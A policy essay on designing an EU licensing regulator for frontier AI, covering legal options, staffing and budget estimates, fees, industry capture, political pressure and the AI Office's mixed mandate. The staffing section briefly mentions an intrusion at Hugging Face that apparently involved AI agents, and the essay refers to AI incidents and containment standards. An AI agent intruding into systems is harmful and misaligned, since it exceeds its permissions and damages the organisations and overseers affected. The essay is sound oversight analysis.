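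The legal case for a licensing agency is stronger than critics sometimes suggest. ESMA already registers credit-rating agencies, inspects them and can withdraw their registration. The EU has also founded an anti-money-laundering authority under Article 114 that will be able to inspect and fine some financial firms directly. It is harder to write criteria for AI that are precise enough to satisfy *Meroni*. The rules could set precise conditions for isolation, monitoring, security against theft and approval by a named person. But they could not define "safe to build" precisely, so the Commission would have to decide on applications to train models with unknown abilities.

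Such an agency would also take years to start work. The Commission proposed the anti-money-laundering authority, which is due to begin supervising firms directly in 2028, in July 2021. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in early 2027 would begin supervising in about 2033.

A treaty body could hold the strongest powers because governments would be giving it authority that the EU lacks. A group of countries could start without the rest, as 17 member states did with the Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023. The body could also admit Britain or the United States, which matters because most frontier training happens outside the EU. But each country would have to ratify the treaty, and EU members could not agree to terms that conflict with existing EU rules on AI. Governments that oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons would also be unlikely to open their laboratories to inspection.

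Strengthening the AI Office is the best first step, mainly because the Office already exists but lacks the necessary powers. Legislators could amend the AI Act to require a licence for the largest training runs, cover models that companies use only internally, extend the rules to the most dangerous biological models, and let inspectors enter data centres and laboratories. The *Meroni* limits on delegation would be a minor problem, and the Office already has some of the specialists it would need.

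The strongest objection to having the Commission handle licensing is that it also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, so it may hesitate to stop an important company. That could justify moving licensing to a separate agency later, with the Commission deciding only the applications that the criteria do not settle. Legislators could make the move easier by writing the licence conditions into the law from the start, so a new agency could apply them unchanged.

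That agency should not cover most robotics. EASA already deals with civil drones, and other authorities deal with cars, machinery and medical devices. They may need help from AI specialists, but inspecting a surgical robot has little in common with inspecting a training run that could produce a self-improving system. If a robotics project did reach the short list, the law could assign that project to the AI regulator and leave the rest of robotics with the existing authorities.

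## Staffing, funding and protecting the agency's independence

A stronger AI Office and a separate licensing agency would need the same kinds of staff. These staff would have to judge research at companies that know more about it than any regulator does and pay far better salaries. Inspectors would also have to understand training code, because the right to inspect it would otherwise achieve little.

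### What the regulator has to be able to do

The regulator needs a few people who follow new research full time to notice dangerous fields early. It has to run or commission tests, enter laboratories and data centres, and investigate reports of accidents and near misses. It must also keep secrets, act within hours in an emergency and reverse decisions that turn out to be wrong.

The AI Office can already do some of this. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office may interview company staff during investigations and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the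 AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some concerned security and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so this small office is also dealing with copyright.

Europe still lacks a public register of serious AI incidents. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish significant incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). Yann LeCun did not sign, because he thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering errors and not signs of an existential risk. He may be right about the cause, but containment standards are meant to deal with engineering errors.

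A regulator that collects test results and security plans becomes a target, which makes it hard to keep them secret. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems, and the hackers later leaked documents about a COVID-19 vaccine. An AI regulator should examine the most sensitive material at the developer's site where it can, and copy as little as possible.

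Aviation offers a good example of a regulator acting quickly and later reversing its decision. EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days after the second crash, then spent more than 22 months checking the repairs before it let the aircraft fly again.

### Staff, budgets and pay

| Body | Staff | Budget | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 145, including 38 in AI safety (July 2026) | €46.5 million set aside at its launch (2024) | EU budget |
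| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million a year (2025) | UK government |
| European Medicines Agency | About 900 (2024) | About €480 million a year (2024) | Fees, about nine-tenths |
| EASA | About 800 (2023) | Roughly €200 million a year (2023) | Mostly fees |

The two established agencies oversee much larger industries, and national authorities do much of their work, so the agencies' size is only a rough guide to how large the new agency should be. The UK institute is the closest comparison for testing, but it doesn't license or fine anyone.

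Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026, and a Commission official told Soares that the safety team had 38. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament that it had more than 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. These differences hardly matter, but it is less clear whether the Office will grow. Soares explains that 38 more posts have been proposed and depend on the EU's 2027 budget, though AP described the staff as already joining.

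Pay is a large part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The UK institute advertised up to about £145,000 in 2025, well above normal civil service pay. Within three months of its founding, it had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier laboratories, according to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. By contrast, the AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, as tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports.

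Creating a separate agency would not solve this, because EU agencies normally use the Commission's pay scales and hire mainly EU citizens. Legislators would have to allow higher pay for a limited number of specialists. The European Central Bank, which sets its own salaries, is a precedent.

### A staffing estimate

The number of people a licensing regulator needs depends on how many cases it handles and how long each takes. Suppose 12 developers each plan two large training runs a year, and the regulator also reviews how each developer uses its models internally.

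| Task | Cases a year | Specialist weeks per case | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for large training runs | 24 | 60 | 1,440 |
| Reviews of internal use | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Licences for dangerous biological models and experiments | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Site inspections | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Serious incidents | 20 | 12 | 240 |
| Total | | | 2,620 |

If each specialist has 32 weeks a year for cases after holidays, training and their own research, the 2,620 weeks of casework require about 82 specialists. Another six would look for new fields, and ten would keep two people on duty around the clock, for a total of 98. With one lawyer, security officer or administrator for every two specialists, the regulator needs 147 people.

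These assumptions are guesses, but not excessive ones. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had less than four working weeks between them, which was too little to study all of the agents' activity in detail. The total would fall to about 105 people if there were six developers instead of 12, and rise to about 215 if each training licence took 120 weeks.

Campaigners have reached similar figures. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150 people, and AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission for 160 by 2030. The two figures may come from the same campaign, so they do little to confirm the estimate. Even if the AI Office gets its 38 extra posts and assigns them all to safety, it will have about 76 people working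 on safety, fewer than the 98 specialists it would need.

Until it has more staff, the Office must choose what to neglect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against devoting all its resources to cyber risks and loss of control because they make headlines. Touzet's advice is better for catastrophic risk, provided that "most capable" includes dangerous specialised biology models.

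### Fees or public money

If each of the 147 staff costs €160,000 a year, including pension and office, the total would be about €24 million. Secure computers and outside tests would add another €40 million, so the regulator would need about €64 million a year. Divided among the 24 training licences, that would be a fee of about €2.6 million each, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a €300 million training run. But a ten-week biology review costs about €75,000 in staff time at these rates, and a fee that large would be enough to stop a safe university project.

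Fees make the companies that create the risk pay for controlling it, and fee income rises with the workload. But an agency that depends on fees has a financial reason to avoid driving away the companies it regulates. If one of the 12 developers left Europe, the agency would lose a twelfth of its fee income, more than €5 million. Fee income can also fall for reasons unrelated to how strict the agency is. The European Chemicals Agency's fee income fell sharply after its last big registration deadline in 2018, and it needed more public money.

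Public funding avoids this dependence but leaves the regulator exposed to budget negotiations. A mixture would work best, with the EU budget paying for permanent staff, inspections and small laboratories, and large developers paying for their own reviews. Developers should pay in advance, and the fee should not depend on whether they get the licence. The money could go into the general EU budget, so that no official's job depends on a particular company. Even then, governments that wanted a weaker regulator could cut its share of the budget.

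### Permanent staff and outside experts

The AI Office has relied on temporary staff from the start. The 2024 plan was for about 20 officials from elsewhere in the Commission and 80 national experts and contract staff, according to Curs de Guvernare's *Birou pentru Inteligență Artificială inaugurat la Bruxelles*. Temporary contracts bring in people who have recently trained frontier models, whose knowledge would be out of date after ten years away from that work.

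Short contracts also create constant vacancies. If all 98 specialists had three-year contracts, about 33 would leave each year. If replacing each one took nine months, about 25 posts would be empty at any time. If half of the specialists were permanent and the rest had five-year contracts, expiring contracts would leave only about seven posts empty. Permanent staff should therefore handle inspections, legal decisions and records, while fixed-term experts design the tests and advise on new methods.

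### Capture by industry

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it supervises. This rarely involves bribery. Officials may hear from companies every day but hardly ever from the public. They may also hope to work for those companies later, and a specialist on a three-year contract has to think about the next job from the start.

The Commission has already faced a dispute over its unpaid envoy on industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens. cash.ch's *KI-Sonderbeauftragte der EU-Kommission will unmenschliche Jobs ersetzen* reports that Siemens lobbies for simpler EU rules, that Snabe says he owns shares in an American AI company, and that the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a complaint. Snabe denies any conflict of interest and says he can keep his roles separate. He advises on policy and does not judge companies, but a licensing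 official with the same interests would have no credibility.

Staff who decide on licences should own no shares in AI companies and should not review a former employer for at least two years. They should also wait before joining a company whose application they judged. These rules make recruitment harder, because most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer, received money from one or hope to do so. Excluding all of them from the process would leave the regulator with too little expertise. It can instead let experts with conflicts of interest explain the technology without voting on the decision, and publish those interests along with the reasons for the decision.

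### Dependence on developers' own tests

A regulator without its own testers has to accept the developer's results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees do much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft. Investigators found that the FAA had not fully understood the 737 MAX software that later contributed to two fatal crashes. Congress tightened the rules on this delegation in 2020 but did not end it, because the FAA could not do all the work itself.

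An AI regulator should choose some tests that the developer has not seen, run them with its own staff, and repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. But outside testers still need the developer's help to use an unreleased model properly. They could also miss the same problems as the developer if they learned their methods at the same few companies.

### Too much caution after a scandal

Officials get blamed when they allow something that causes an accident, but hardly anyone notices when their refusal delays a medicine. This imbalance grows after a scandal. In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots, although the European Medicines Agency advised that its benefits outweighed the risks. Most resumed within days, once the agency had reviewed the cases. The clots were a real side effect, so if the pause was a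 mistake, the mistake was to stop using the vaccine during a deadly wave of infections while experts checked.

A company or university that is refused a licence should be able to appeal to a specialist board separate from the team that made the decision, and then to a court. EASA and the European Chemicals Agency already have such boards. Appeals only help applicants who can afford them, and nobody appeals on behalf of the people a careless approval puts at risk. An outside review every three years should therefore examine a sample of approvals as well as refusals. The reviewers may still struggle to tell whether a refusal prevented a disaster.

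### Political pressure

Pressure on the agency may come from abroad or from home. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026, Soares reports, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. In September, a spokesman for Germany's digital ministry said it did not consider a halt to AI development in Europe workable, according to Trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, pushed the other way, complaining that enforcement of the AI Act fell short of what he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

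The head of the regulator should serve a single fixed term, and only a court should be able to dismiss them, for serious misconduct. Publishing the reasons for a decision makes it harder to change that decision quietly, although the regulator would have to remove details that could help an attacker. Politicians could still change the law or cut the regulator's budget. The regulator shouldn't be completely immune from political pressure, because legislators have to decide how much risk society will accept, and the legal limits on delegated powers reflect that.

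### Promoting and policing the same technology

A 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting jobs of encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and making sure the stations were safe. By the early 1970s critics argued that the commission put promotion ahead of safety. At long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of the commission's own experts doubted that the systems would work as promised, and it emerged that managers had discouraged such doubts.

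Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new energy research agency took over development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975. The law no longer gave one agency both jobs, but the new regulator inherited many of its predecessor's staff and habits. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

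Separating promotion from control solved one problem but left the regulator exposed to others. Critics later said its licensing was too slow and expensive. Some blamed this for the very few reactors that American companies ordered for decades, though high costs and weak demand had begun to reduce orders before the accident. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners.

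The AI Office has much the same mixture of jobs. Its six units, listed in data.europa.eu's *European AI Office*, include ones for regulation, safety, innovation and "excellence in AI and robotics". The European Commission says the Office should strengthen the EU's competitiveness and economic growth as well as enforce the law. Combining these jobs is somewhat useful, because people who fund research hear about new methods early. But an official who has spent years helping a European company grow should not decide whether to stop its most important training run.

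The Commission could move the promotional units to another department without waiting for a new agency. The same commissioner might still oversee both departments, so the law should also bar that commissioner from intervening in individual licensing decisions. If companies still won exceptions through political contacts, that would be good evidence that a separate agency is needed.

### What the Transformative AI Strategy recommends

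In September 2026 a group of economists, former officials and computer scientists published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group, which included Margrethe Vestager, a former Commission vice-president, and the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion. One of the strategy's three aims is to build public institutions that can cope with rapid change in AI.

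The group's main recommendation for EU institutions is to bring in frontier AI experts and the technology itself, according to Tech.eu. It also wants governments to include AI threats in their crisis plans and, according to Trend, wants Europe to lead the world market in testing and safety technology. A licensing regulator's staff would need to use capable models themselves, if only to read the enormous records that AI agents leave behind, and a European testing industry would let them hire testers other than the developers. Specialists whom the AI Office consulted likewise told it that institutions need the capacity and structures to act at the speed of frontier AI (European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*).

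A regulator with expert staff can still lack independence. Under the strategy, Europe would also commit €100 billion to data centres, attract €1.5 trillion from private investors and secure access to frontier models, most of which are foreign. Governments that depend on a few companies for investment and access will find it harder to let a regulator refuse those companies a licence. The officials who negotiate such deals should therefore have no say in licensing.

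The group's working method was a sensible compromise. The group took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions. Industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto, and the other contributors could ignore their comments.
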